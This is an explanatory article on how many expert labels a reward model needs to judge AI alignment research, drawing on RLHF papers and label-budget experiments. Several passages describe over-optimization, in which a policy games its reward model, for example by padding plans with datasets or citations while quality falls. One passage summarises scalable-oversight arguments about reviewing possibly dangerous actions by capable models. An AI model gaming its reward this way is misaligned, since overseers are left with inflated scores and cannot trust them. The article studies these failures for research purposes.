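# How many expert preference labels a research-quality reward model needs

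## What a reward model learns from expert judgments

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts how highly a judge would rate a piece of work. Language model developers have people rate a limited number of outputs, train the reward model to predict those ratings, and then use it to score the far larger number of outputs that the language model produces during training. The whole technique, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known through ChatGPT, and most of its uses since have involved judging chatbot answers. It could also be applied to AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Experienced alignment researchers would then judge research proposals, experiment plans or papers written by an AI model.

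### Why research quality needs a learned judge

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every output. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often produce one by checking the answer or running the code. Some alignment research can also be scored automatically. In the experiment behind Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI models looked for ways to use weak models to teach stronger ones, and each idea was scored automatically. In August 2026, Anthropic reported another experiment, in which its model Claude trained other models to do better on public benchmarks of common alignment failures. The company nonetheless called measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", and a good part of the field has no benchmark at all. Examples in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) include forecasting the risks of future AI systems, where nobody can yet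 check the forecast, and detecting deception, which depends on correctly attributing beliefs and intentions to a model. For such work, the best available standard is the judgment of experienced researchers.

Experts cannot read everything that training produces. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write 1,000-word plans for the first experiment of an alignment project. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for the expert. Training directly on the stronger model's scores gave large gains but took on the order of 100,000 graded plans. Human researchers in the TASTE study had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals, or six minutes each. At that pace, grading 100,000 plans for a single training run would take 10,000 hours, or at least five years of one person's full-time work. A reward model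 avoids most of this work through label amortization, which means that the effort of one expert judgment is spread over the many outputs the model can then score.

Asking an existing model for its opinion, without collecting any labels, would cost even less, but the evidence on this is mixed. TASTE consists of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model tested in August 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with an experienced researcher's preference 60% of the time, and nearly all the other models were close to the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared three somewhat older models with 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas, and no model's correlation with the experts exceeded 0.35 on any dimension, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

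*IdeaScientist* (2026), by contrast, found that the best model judges agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. On 50 proposals, the top three model judges correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the average of two experts, who correlated at 0.56 with each other. This comparison slightly favors the models, because the average of two experts' scores is less noisy than one expert's. A third expert who correlated at 0.56 with each of the two should correlate at about 0.63 with their average. The 50 proposals also came from nine different systems, which probably made good and bad ones easier to tell apart than in TASTE, where one system wrote all the proposals. Training a model requires the harder kind of judgment, because the outputs to be ranked all come from the same model.

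### The training loop

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues built the modern form of the method for simulated robots and Atari games, using human feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the version for language models, which starts from a model that can already follow instructions.

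1. The policy, meaning the model in training, writes several outputs for each of many prompts. In Ye and Benton's experiment a prompt was a project proposal and an output was an experiment plan.
2. Experts judge a sample of these outputs.
3. Developers fit the reward model to the judgments. The reward model is usually a language model too, with an added final layer that produces a single number.
4. The policy writes new outputs and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Almost all the outputs of a training run arise at this step, and no expert reads them.
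5. Experts judge a sample from the changed policy, developers update the reward model, and training resumes at step 4.

The fifth step is there because of over-optimization, which is training past the point where the reward model's score still rises but true quality falls. A reward model only approximates the experts' judgments, and reinforcement learning is good at exploiting its errors. Suppose that experts tend to prefer plans that name specific datasets and baselines, because careful researchers usually name them. The reward model learns this pattern, so the policy fills its plans with datasets and baselines, and the score keeps rising after the ideas have stopped improving. Lambert separates this from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimized policy scores higher on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score is a flawed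 measure of quality.

When Ye and Benton trained against an unimproved reward model, the expert's score rose at first and then fell within a few hundred steps. The turning point could vary a good deal between runs, and they found the damage difficult to reverse. Other researchers have measured how far extra labels postpone the turning point.

### How choices become scores

Experts in the standard version do not give the reward model any scores to copy. They say which of two outputs is better, and the scores have to be inferred. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden score r and that the chance of a judge preferring A to B depends on the difference between the two scores:

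P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. To train the reward model, developers adjust it so as to make the experts' recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice they minimize a loss, which for each comparison is

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

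Suppose the reward model gives plan A a score of 2 and plan B a score of 1. The difference is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the predicted chance that an expert prefers A is 1/1.37, or 73%. If the expert chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 (with natural logarithms). If the expert chooses B, the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score gap is proportional to the probability the model gave to the other answer, so the gradient is almost three times as large when the expert chooses B (0.73 against 0.27). With a gap of 3, the predicted chance of A would be 95%, and the model would learn very little from an expert choosing A.

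Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the formula's predictions, so the scores are only relative. A plan can therefore win its comparison and still not be worth pursuing. This is a limitation in research, where the most useful verdict may be that none of the ideas deserves funding. The formula also implies that a judge almost never errs when the difference in quality is large. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that their raters answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the comparison.

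### What counts as one label

Published label counts combine different kinds of labels. The simplest is the preference label, one judge's choice of the better of two outputs, which carries at most one bit of information. On many forms, judges also rate how much better the chosen output is, on a scale of five or eight points, but Lambert notes that developers often reduce this rating to a binary choice before training.

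A judge can also score each output on its own. Scores supply the absolute standard that comparisons lack, provided that judges use the scale in the same way. In TASTE, a 1 meant a proposal comparable to the output of a typical language model and a 5 meant one comparable to the work of a full-time safety researcher. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Their reward models for simulated robots learned much better from comparisons than from scores, even when a computer supplied the scores without error. In the Atari games, neither comparisons nor scores were consistently better.

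The third kind is the rich label, an expert's written assessment, usually with a score attached. A Bradley-Terry model cannot use the text. The generative reward models described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) could be trained on experts' critiques, since they write a critique of an output before they score it. Ye and Benton tested what the text adds in a second experiment on short stories. A reward model trained on the expert's scores alone was over-optimized within 200 steps after every update, while one trained on the same number of full written assessments resisted over-optimization for far longer. The expert was again an AI model, so how much a human's comments would add is untested.

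Counts are hard to compare because one sitting can yield all three kinds. A TASTE researcher who spent 90 minutes on five prompts, with three proposals for each, produced 15 overall scores. Those scores imply up to 15 comparisons between proposals for the same prompt, or 105 if any two proposals can be compared. The 105 are far from independent, because misjudging one proposal affects 14 of them. Similarly, before Baig and colleagues limited how often a proposal could appear, a single one appeared in 40 of their 166 pairs. Expert-hours are the safer unit, and a label count means little without the time each label took.

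### Training, testing and refreshing

Some labels have to be kept out of training to test whether the reward model predicts experts' judgments on outputs it has not seen. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models side by side and held back about 37% of the data from each for this purpose. Testing can take more labels than training. In one of their methods, Ye and Benton gave the reward model written grading instructions, based on ten of the expert's assessments, instead of retraining it. Choosing between candidate instructions took 960 graded plans, and every later check for over-optimization took another 100. They estimate that a clean measurement of agreement between reward model and expert needs around a thousand graded plans. TASTE uses its labels only for testing, and with 92 pairs, each model's measured accuracy is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

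Other labels are used to update the reward model after the policy has changed. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the comparisons at the start of training, their system for learning the video game Pong sometimes avoided losing points but didn't try to score, and played endless identical rallies. The early comparisons had covered too little of the game. Ye and Benton used two schedules to retrain their reward model on experiment plans. The lighter one used 3,000 graded plans for the first version and another 1,500 for each update, so after two updates half of the labels had gone to updating the model.

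Lambert describes commercial suppliers delivering preference data in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, so that the judgments apply to the current model. Alignment researchers would also have to be available during training, because judgments made a year in advance would be about an outdated policy.

### Hilton's question

In *How much alignment data will we need in the long run* (August 2022), the researcher Jacob Hilton asked how much human data it would take to align AI systems in general. He wrote that the answer matters because it determines what kind of effort to prepare for. If the amount is large, developers must delegate the labelling, which requires them to choose and train labellers, control quality, and guard against people who insert errors on purpose. One commenter pointed to Google, which had thousands of professional raters following a 200-page handbook on what makes a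 good search result. If the amount is small, several people can scrutinize every label.

Hilton expected developers in practice to combine many cheap labels of modest quality with a few carefully checked ones. He called this trade-off a quality-quantity curve, and restated the question as how likely a given curve is to produce an aligned system. He thought a little data might be enough, because larger models learn from fewer examples and a model that already understands what people want may need little data to learn to pursue it. He also saw reasons more might be needed, since a reward carries very little information per output and harder, more specialized tasks leave more to specify. When a commenter suggested aiming for under a few hundred hours of feedback, Hilton replied that RLHF at the time already used thousands, and that developers could probably afford more than a hundred times as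 much.

Research quality is a narrower target than alignment in general, but it involves a sharper tradeoff between many delegated labels and a few heavily checked ones. With a handbook, a careful outsider can learn to rate search results competently, but is much less likely to learn to judge alignment proposals. Label quality may therefore drop steeply as soon as people outside a small group do the labelling.

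There are four views on how many labels are needed. The conventional view is that a research reward model needs tens of thousands of preference labels, as chatbot reward models have, and that a determined developer could pay for them. A second view is that a few thousand rich labels would be enough, because a model learns much more from a written assessment than from a choice. A third view is that other signals can replace most expert labels. For example, *HARPA* (2025) uses the results of running the proposed experiments, while *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) uses a proposal's resemblance to research published later, then checks with experts on 120 pairs. The fourth view is that no number is sufficient, because a strong enough policy will find the errors in any reward model, including errors the experts made.

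## The view that tens of thousands of labels are needed and affordable

The conventional estimate comes from existing reward models. Most of those that judge text used tens of thousands of preference labels or more. InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, took about 50,000 comparisons and about 300,000 training episodes, according to Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind it. An episode is one output that the policy writes and the reward model scores. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike called this amount of feedback "pretty moderate and achievable" and pointed out that people could even have labelled every episode by hand.

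The same numbers look manageable for research. At the TASTE researchers' pace, comparing 50,000 pairs of proposals would take 10,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for five people.

### Label counts since 2017

The first reward models of this kind needed only hours of human time. Contractors for Christiano and colleagues compared video clips one or two seconds long and usually answered within five seconds. With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots did nearly as well as those trained on the true score.

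Judging text took many more labels. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), people compared short summaries of Reddit posts. For *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021), they compared answers from a model that searches the web and cites what it finds. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended the method to almost any written request, which produced InstructGPT. Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022). Meta collected more than a million comparisons for the chatbot described in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023).

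In the table, a token is a word or a piece of one, so 48 tokens come to about 35 words.

| Project | What people judged | Type of label | Human labels | Labellers | Time, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Clips of simulated robots and Atari games | Choice of two | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per game | Mostly contractors | 3–5 seconds each; 30 minutes to 5 hours per experiment |
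| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries under 48 tokens | Choice of two, with confidence | 64,832 | Trained contractors | "Thousands" of hours |
| Nakano and colleagues, 2021 | Answers with references | Choice of two, ties allowed | 21,548, of which about 16,000 for training | 56 contractors, mostly graduates | About 10 minutes each |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Answers to varied requests | Ranking of 4–9 answers | 51,094 prompts, of which 33,207 for training | About 40 contractors | About 20,000 hours, including other work |
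| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Replies in a conversation | Choice of two | 118,000 for helpfulness, 44,000 for harmlessness | Crowdworkers, about 20 of whom supplied most of the data | – |
| Touvron and colleagues, 2023 | Replies in a conversation | Choice of two, with strength | 1,418,091 | Paid annotators | – |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | Answers on general, scientific, coding and multilingual tasks | Choice of two, with strength | More than 40,000 | Paid annotators | – |

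Leike's 50,000 is probably the number of prompts, since the training and validation prompts for InstructGPT's reward model add up to 51,094. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers for each prompt. Ranking four answers produces six pairs and ranking nine produces 36, so the training prompts alone could have yielded between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. But those pairs overlap heavily, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as if they were separate labels, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. The training data is therefore better described as 33,000 ranking tasks, each of which took more work than a single comparison.

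Recent practice is harder to establish. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF book, that as of 2026 no open-model developer has released all its human preference data along with its collection methods. The mix of human and AI labels behind the newest models is also unknown. Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series, which includes HelpSteer3-Preference, as the largest recent human-labelled release. Some newer collections, such as the one behind Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025), are far larger, but AI models produced most of their labels. Public human-labelled datasets have stayed at roughly the conventional size, and private ones may be much bigger.

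### What the labels achieved

Reward models trained on this many labels agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. In an experiment on InstructGPT's data, reward models predicted their training labellers' choices 72.4% of the time, while two labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Accuracy fell only to 69.6% for labellers outside the training data, so the reward models had learned more than the habits of particular people. In TASTE, models not trained on expert labels were much worse than a second expert at predicting an expert's preferences. On the conventional view, tens of thousands of labels would close most of that gap, as they did for chatbots.

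WebGPT is the nearest precedent for research. Its contractors read two answers with their references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and marked how well they supported each claim before giving a verdict. Each comparison took about ten minutes, for a total of about 3,600 hours. People preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. About 16,000 labels, each a slow and demanding judgment by an educated person, were therefore enough to train a useful reward model.

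Nakano and colleagues also trained the reward model to predict some of the extra annotations, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. This is some evidence against replacing many simple labels with fewer, more detailed ones, although the annotations were mostly ratings and marks, which carry less information than a written critique.

WebGPT is a weaker precedent for training a policy. Its best model generated 64 answers, from which the reward model selected one. People preferred the selected answer to the same model's answer without this selection 68% of the time. For reinforcement learning against the same kind of reward model, the figure was only 58%, and combining the two methods added little. Nakano and colleagues list over-optimization among several possible reasons. Their 16,000 labels were enough for choosing among finished answers, but it is less clear that they were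 enough for reinforcement learning, which a research reward model is meant to support.

### What the labels cost

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reports that InstructGPT took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing used in GPT-3's original training. It does not break down the hours by type of work, but contractors also wrote example answers and evaluated finished models, so ranking took only part of the time. Even if ranking had taken all 20,000 hours, it would have averaged about 23 minutes per prompt, or between three and six minutes per answer.

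Developers could spend far more than this. Hilton told a commenter that they could afford over a hundred times the thousands of hours that were then usual. Hilton expected developers to be willing to pay an alignment tax (the extra cost of making a system aligned) of more than 1% of total training costs, "essentially because people don't want to die". If a developer spends $1 billion on training a model, 1% is $10 million. At $200 an hour, that would buy 50,000 hours of expert time, or a full hour for each of 50,000 labels.

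Such a budget would cover ordinary preference data at market prices. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small and says that teams probably waste millions of dollars on data that never reaches a final model, a loss that developers already accept as a normal expense.

Leike adds that judging research takes much less work than producing it. Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. In an experiment where two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on acceptance 77% of the time, which Leike considers high for so little effort. But the conference rejects most papers, so much of this agreement could be chance. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the two would still agree 62% of the time. The comparison of hours is more convincing,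 although three hours is a long time for one label. A single three-hour review for each of 50,000 papers would take 150,000 hours, more than seven times InstructGPT's total.

### Where the extrapolation is weak

Most of the labels in the table were quick judgments of short texts. If the "thousands" of hours that Stiennon and colleagues paid for were 5,000, each comparison took under five minutes, including time spent on other steps. Replies in Meta's data averaged 234 tokens, or about 175 words. A 1,000-word experiment plan from Ye and Benton's study is almost six times as long, and a finished paper is much longer still.

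The developers also chose or designed tasks that ordinary people could judge. Bai and colleagues picked conversation partly because they wanted tasks to be "as intuitive and familiar as possible". In WebGPT, contractors checked whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported an answer, not whether the answer was true, because Nakano and colleagues thought that independent fact-checking would be difficult and subjective. An expert judging a research proposal can use references to confirm that earlier work exists, but not to establish that a new experiment is worth running.

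Researchers could delegate the labelling because the tasks were accessible. Stiennon and colleagues had limited time to compare summaries themselves, so they hired labellers and gave them detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room. The labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so for summaries the trained labellers were as good as the researchers.

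Bai and colleagues gave their crowdworkers much more freedom, and the crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. They often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. The resulting assistant was still useful, so rough labels can be good enough for a chatbot. In research, the equivalent mistake would be preferring proposals with impressive but irrelevant citations, and a policy trained on such labels would learn to add such citations.

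If contractors can't replace alignment researchers, a larger budget helps much less. InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors worked 20,000 hours in total, or about 500 hours each. The five busiest WebGPT contractors supplied half the data, which is also about 500 hours each if they did a typical mix of tasks. An alignment researcher who spent 500 hours labeling would lose about three months of full-time research. A hundred times InstructGPT's total would be two million hours, or 1,000 people working full-time for a year. A wealthy company could hire that many contractors, but there are few experienced alignment researchers, and higher pay doesn't quickly create more.

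Even much larger professions have trouble meeting demand. Lambert reports that data suppliers are short of labellers, and that customers have to book mathematics and coding work weeks ahead. Science as a whole can divide the work among more people. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* used 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas, so it is possible to collect tens of thousands of expert labels. But if thousands of scientists took part, as the title indicates, each needed to supply only about a dozen.

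The counts are also poor evidence of how many labels a reward model strictly needs, because developers stopped collecting them for practical reasons. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing for the same experiment about $25, so they saw little point in cutting the number of labels much further. Nakano and colleagues had gathered many of their comparisons to evaluate different versions of WebGPT, and reused them for training rather than waste them. Meta's reward models were still becoming more accurate at 1.4 million comparisons, so that count does not show where more labels stop helping.

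The coverage of a preference dataset can matter more than its size. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) found no consensus on how large such a dataset should be. In the paper's tests, a reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons from one public dataset scored higher on a standard benchmark than one trained on 140,000 from another. The number of labels used in a chatbot project may therefore be more than ten times too high or too low for a different purpose.

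Some label counts also leave out cheaper data used to train the reward models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes that Anthropic first trained its reward models on votes from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. Meta mixed its own comparisons with public datasets. A research reward model trained on expert labels alone would not benefit from such data.

### How research would change the count

Several features of research should raise the number of labels needed, and the most important may be that good work is rare. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less accurate when both replies in a pair were good. Good replies were scarce in the data and tended to have similar scores, and telling them apart may take more ability. Suppose one AI-written proposal in 50 is worth pursuing. Of 50,000 random pairs, about 2,000 would contain at least one good proposal, and only about 20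 would contain two. A reward model trained on those pairs would learn to reject bad proposals long before it could rank good ones.

Developers can improve these odds by selecting what experts see. More than a third of Anthropic's comparisons used replies that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, usually 16, or that came from a model that reinforcement learning had already improved. The same approach would work for proposals if the early reward model were accurate enough to find the promising ones.

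Small differences in quality also make preferences harder to predict. After training on more than a million labels, Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted people's choices 81% of the time when they considered one reply significantly better, but only 55% of the time when they saw almost no difference. Research proposals from a single policy will often be this close.

Covering more kinds of research also takes more labels. Alignment research includes forecasts, theoretical arguments and experiments on models, and an expert's verdict on one kind of work may be a poor guide to another. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The safety model, which was trained on about 90% safety data, predicted only 56% of people's choices about helpfulness, compared with 63% for the helpfulness model.

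Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons of longer clips were more informative for the reward model than comparisons of shorter ones, but less informative per frame watched. If text behaves similarly, a verdict on a whole paper would be more informative than a verdict on a paragraph, but less informative per hour of reading. Labeling whole papers would then take more expert-hours, even if it took fewer labels.

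Other features should lower the count. Research is narrower than the range of requests a chatbot gets. InstructGPT's prompts included stories, brainstorming, summaries and factual questions, and its reward model had to learn what makes a good answer to each. A developer could narrow the task further by starting with one type of output, such as experiment plans for a single area of alignment. But narrowness alone doesn't guarantee a small count, since the 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries all concerned one task.

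Stronger base models should help more. InstructGPT's reward model had six billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and started from GPT-3. Current models are far more capable and know much more about machine learning, so they have less to learn from expert labels about what a sound experiment looks like. Touvron and colleagues found that larger reward models were more accurate than smaller ones trained on similar amounts of data. The models' poor results in TASTE weaken this argument.

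The required standard may matter as much as any of these features. Stiennon and colleagues mention an earlier project in which Böhm and colleagues used ratings of only 2,500 news summaries to train a model. People preferred its summaries to those of a model trained on ROUGE, a crude automatic measure of overlapping words. Stiennon and colleagues used about 26 times as many labels, and people preferred their model's summaries to ones written by humans. The projects differed in other ways, including the strength of their models, but the second also met a much higher standard. A research reward model that only had to discard weak proposals might need far fewer labels than one that had to identify the best.

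## The view that a few thousand detailed expert reviews are enough

On this view, a few thousand judgments are enough if the experts take their time and write down their reasons. With 10,000 expert-hours, a developer could collect 100,000 judgments at six minutes each, 10,000 at an hour each, or about 3,300 at three hours each, the time a conference review takes in Leike's example.

### The cost of each judgment

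*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (Shlegeris, 2024) provides the economic argument for slow judgments. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to assess what an AI system does even when the system is very capable. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, describes a case where humans could understand any single action if they spent long enough on it, but the system takes too many actions for them to do this for each one. He considers this case more central than the one people writing about scalable oversight usually imagine, in which actions have flaws that no human could understand.

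A developer has to decide how much human labor to spend reviewing each action, and this budget determines how subtle a flaw the reviewers can catch. Shlegeris expects much of the risk to come from early transformative models, which could change the world without being much smarter than people. A review costing as much as the whole AI project would catch almost any dangerous action by such a model, but a review with a realistic budget could easily miss one.

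In the discussion below the post, one participant gives the example of reviewing a change that an AI agent submits to a program. The reviewer may have to study parts of the existing code, the tests the agent added, and the full record of its work. The reviewer needs to judge only how good the change is, not work out the best possible one. An expert reading an experiment plan is in a similar position. Six minutes may be enough to see whether the plan is coherent. In an hour, the expert could also look up the closest earlier work and consider whether the proposed measurement would answer the question.

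How many labels a developer needs depends on how much the model learns from each example, or its sample efficiency. Shlegeris suggests that if larger models are more sample-efficient, the best strategy may be to produce "many fewer and much more expensive labels" than developers use today. Shlegeris presents this as a neglected possibility and asks for experiments on the tradeoff.

Some evidence from mathematics supports the premise. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models consistently needed fewer training examples, although the advantage shrank as models grew and seemed to approach a limit. When distinct examples were scarce, training on the same ones several times kept improving the models. A developer could reuse expensive reviews in the same way. But an expert's review can be mistaken, whereas a mathematical answer is either right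 or wrong, and training repeatedly on a mistaken review would reinforce the mistake.

The argument also requires that extra time improves judgments. This is plausible for experiment plans and papers, where an expert can check claims and references. It is less plausible for forecasts about future AI systems, because two experts may disagree just as much after ten more hours of thought.

Shlegeris points out that slow reviews also cause delay. Oversight can fail because it produces too few labels (low throughput) or because the labels arrive too late (high latency), and latency hurts training that relies on fresh labels. If each reward model update took 1,500 hour-long reviews, ten experts working full-time would need about a month, and policy training would be delayed until they finished.

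### Splitting a budget between cheap and good labels

Three months after Shlegeris's post, Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested how best to divide a labelling budget between good and weak labels. They used yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct. Good labels were the true answers, and weak labels came from a small model with 0.5 billion parameters. The study gave them made-up prices of $1 and $0.10 each. An hour of an expert's time likewise costs ten times as much as six minutes.

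They then trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, on the weak labels first and the good ones second, and looked for the best way to split each budget between the two. The table gives their results, averaged over several tasks. Random guessing would score 50%. The label counts are approximate because they are calculated from the prices and best splits that Mallen and Belrose report.

| Budget | Weak labels | Good labels | Accuracy |
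|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 170 | 0 | 60% |
| $65 | 650 | 0 | 70% |
| $257 | 1,200 | 130 | 77% |
| $1,025 | 420 | 980 | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0 | 4,097 | 87% |

With a very small budget, the developer can't afford enough good labels for the model to learn anything from them, so it's better to buy weak ones. With a moderate budget, the developer can train the model on weak labels until it has learned most of what it can from them, then correct it with a small number of good ones. Once the developer can afford about a thousand good labels, weak ones add almost nothing. This pattern changed little when Mallen and Belrose varied the price of a weak label. A budget of a few thousand expert reviews would fall in the range where they found it best to buy only good labels.

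Good labels also became relatively more useful as models grew. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many academic subjects, 256 or 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out the ability of Llama-3 8B, but they brought out most of the ability of the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy after ten examples. Mallen and Belrose call the GPT-4o-mini result weak evidence because the model had received other training that may have made the test easier, and because OpenAI's fine-tuning service may work differently from their own method.

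A more serious difficulty is that a research reward model may need judgment that the underlying model lacks, and teaching it could take many more labels. Mallen and Belrose describe their fine-tuning as elicitation, which means getting a model to use knowledge it already has. A few dozen or a few hundred examples improved the models' answers to unrelated questions, so the examples can't have taught them the answers. The poor results in TASTE don't show whether the models lack research judgment or have it and fail to use it when simply asked for their opinion. Fine-tuning them on expert labels would help to tell which.

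Mallen and Belrose tested only yes-or-no questions, and they trained models to answer those questions, not to serve as reward models, which must withstand reinforcement learning. Their good labels were also simple answers without explanations, so their results support paying for accuracy but not the further claim that experts should explain their verdicts.

### Training a model to write experiment plans

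In a May 2026 experiment, Ye and Benton tested written explanations on a task from alignment research. They had about 300 research proposals for training and another 60 for testing. For each proposal, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to plan the first experiment, specifying the exact models, data and measurements so that someone could carry it out without further decisions. The experiment had to take one person about a week, with a budget of $30,000 a month, and the plan had to justify why this experiment would reveal the most in the least time.

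Claude Opus 4.5 stood in for the expert. For each plan, it wrote a detailed report on strengths and weaknesses, discussed what score the plan deserved, and then scored it from 0 to 100. A 0 meant a plan that an uninformed outsider might write, a 50 meant one at the level of a median alignment researcher, and a 100 meant one at the level of a world-class researcher.

Ye and Benton first trained Haiku directly on Opus's scores to see how much improvement was possible. Each training step used 16 proposals and eight plans for each, or 128 plans, so the roughly 100,000 graded plans correspond to about 800 steps. They then measured cheaper methods by the performance gap recovered:

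gap recovered = (score with the cheaper method − starting score) / (score with direct expert scoring − starting score)

If Haiku's plans started at 40 points and direct scoring raised them to 60, a cheaper method that reached 47 would have recovered 35% of the gap. (These scores are only an illustration.)

The cheaper methods all used a weaker model instead of Opus as the reward model during training. Whenever Opus's score stopped rising, Ye and Benton collected new assessments and updated the reward model. They compared changing only its instructions with fine-tuning it.

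### Updating the instructions

Changing the reward model's instructions takes fewer resources. In the main version of this method, a language model studied examples that both the expert and the weaker grader had assessed. It identified where they differed, worked out which criteria the expert seemed to care about and how much weight each deserved, and wrote a rubric that assigned points to each criterion. The reward model then used this rubric to grade new plans. In another version, the reward model saw examples of the expert's assessments for the same proposal before it graded a plan.

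For experiment plans, these methods recovered up to 35% of the gap using about 3,000 graded plans, about 30 times fewer expert samples than direct scoring. But a reward model with only its original instructions recovered 39%. Each method was run only once or twice, so the difference between 35% and 39% could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the rubrics helped.

The same approach looked more useful in Ye and Benton's other experiment, in which the policy, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, learned to write short stories with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. It also recovered up to 35% of the gap with 50 times fewer samples, but the grader without a rubric was much weaker. Ye and Benton suggest that more intelligent models may benefit less from explicit guidance on how to grade. If so, rubrics will become less valuable as models improve. The features that separate a good experiment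 plan from a mediocre one may also be hard to express as general rules.

The 39% result doesn't mean that a developer could manage without experts, since only the expert's scores showed when to stop training.

### Fine-tuning on written assessments

Fine-tuning closed the whole gap. Ye and Benton trained the reward model to reproduce the complete response that Opus, the expert, gave to a plan, including the report, the discussion of the score and the score itself. They then used the reward model's final score as the reward.

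The experiments tested several label budgets, each with one batch of labels for the first reward model and a smaller batch for each update. The totals below cover the first model and two updates.

| Task | Setting | First version | Each update | Total | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment plans | Light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 6,000 | All |
| Experiment plans | Heavy | 6,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 | All |
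| Short stories | Ultra-light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 6,000 | About 80% |
| Short stories | Light | 9,000 | 4,500 | 18,000 | About 80% |
| Short stories | Heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | All |

Ye and Benton report full recovery on experiment plans with 10 times fewer samples than direct scoring. Direct scoring took on the order of 100,000 samples, so the more sample-efficient method needed somewhere between 6,000 and 10,000 graded plans in total. "A few thousand" is accurate for the first version of the reward model but too low for the whole run.

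Story writing needed more labels for a full recovery, even though it sounds like the easier task. One reason may be that the weaker grader started much further from the expert. Ye and Benton attribute the 80% results mainly to instability late in training, which better settings might have prevented, so a shortage of labels may not have limited the results at smaller budgets.

Fine-tuning also seems to require a minimum number of reviews. When Ye and Benton fine-tuned the story grader on a small number of assessments, it agreed with the expert less than it had before. Agreement rose above the original level only with more assessments and repeated passes through them. Ye and Benton recommend a first batch of between 1,000 and 10,000. They found no benefit from choosing which outputs the expert should grade, so careful selection may not lower this minimum. A developer who fine-tuned a reward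 model this way on 300 excellent reviews could end up with a worse grader than the original.

In the experiment on plans, there were 250 training steps between updates, and each step used 128 plans, so the reward model scored 32,000 plans per round. That is about 11 scores for each of the first 3,000 expert assessments and about 21 for each of the 1,500 in a later round. InstructGPT's 50,000 comparisons supported 300,000 episodes, or six each. Each written assessment therefore supported more training than each comparison, but only by a factor of two to four.

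A developer can get more from the same labels by reusing the final reward model. In the story experiment, Ye and Benton retrained the original policy from the start against the updated reward models. Training against either the second or the third version recovered the whole gap. Training against the first did not, because that version had learned only from stories by the untrained policy, which didn't show how reinforcement learning would change them. Expert labels on a trained policy's outputs can therefore support several training runs. This would save less labeling if the next run started from a newer and better model, because its outputs would be different again.

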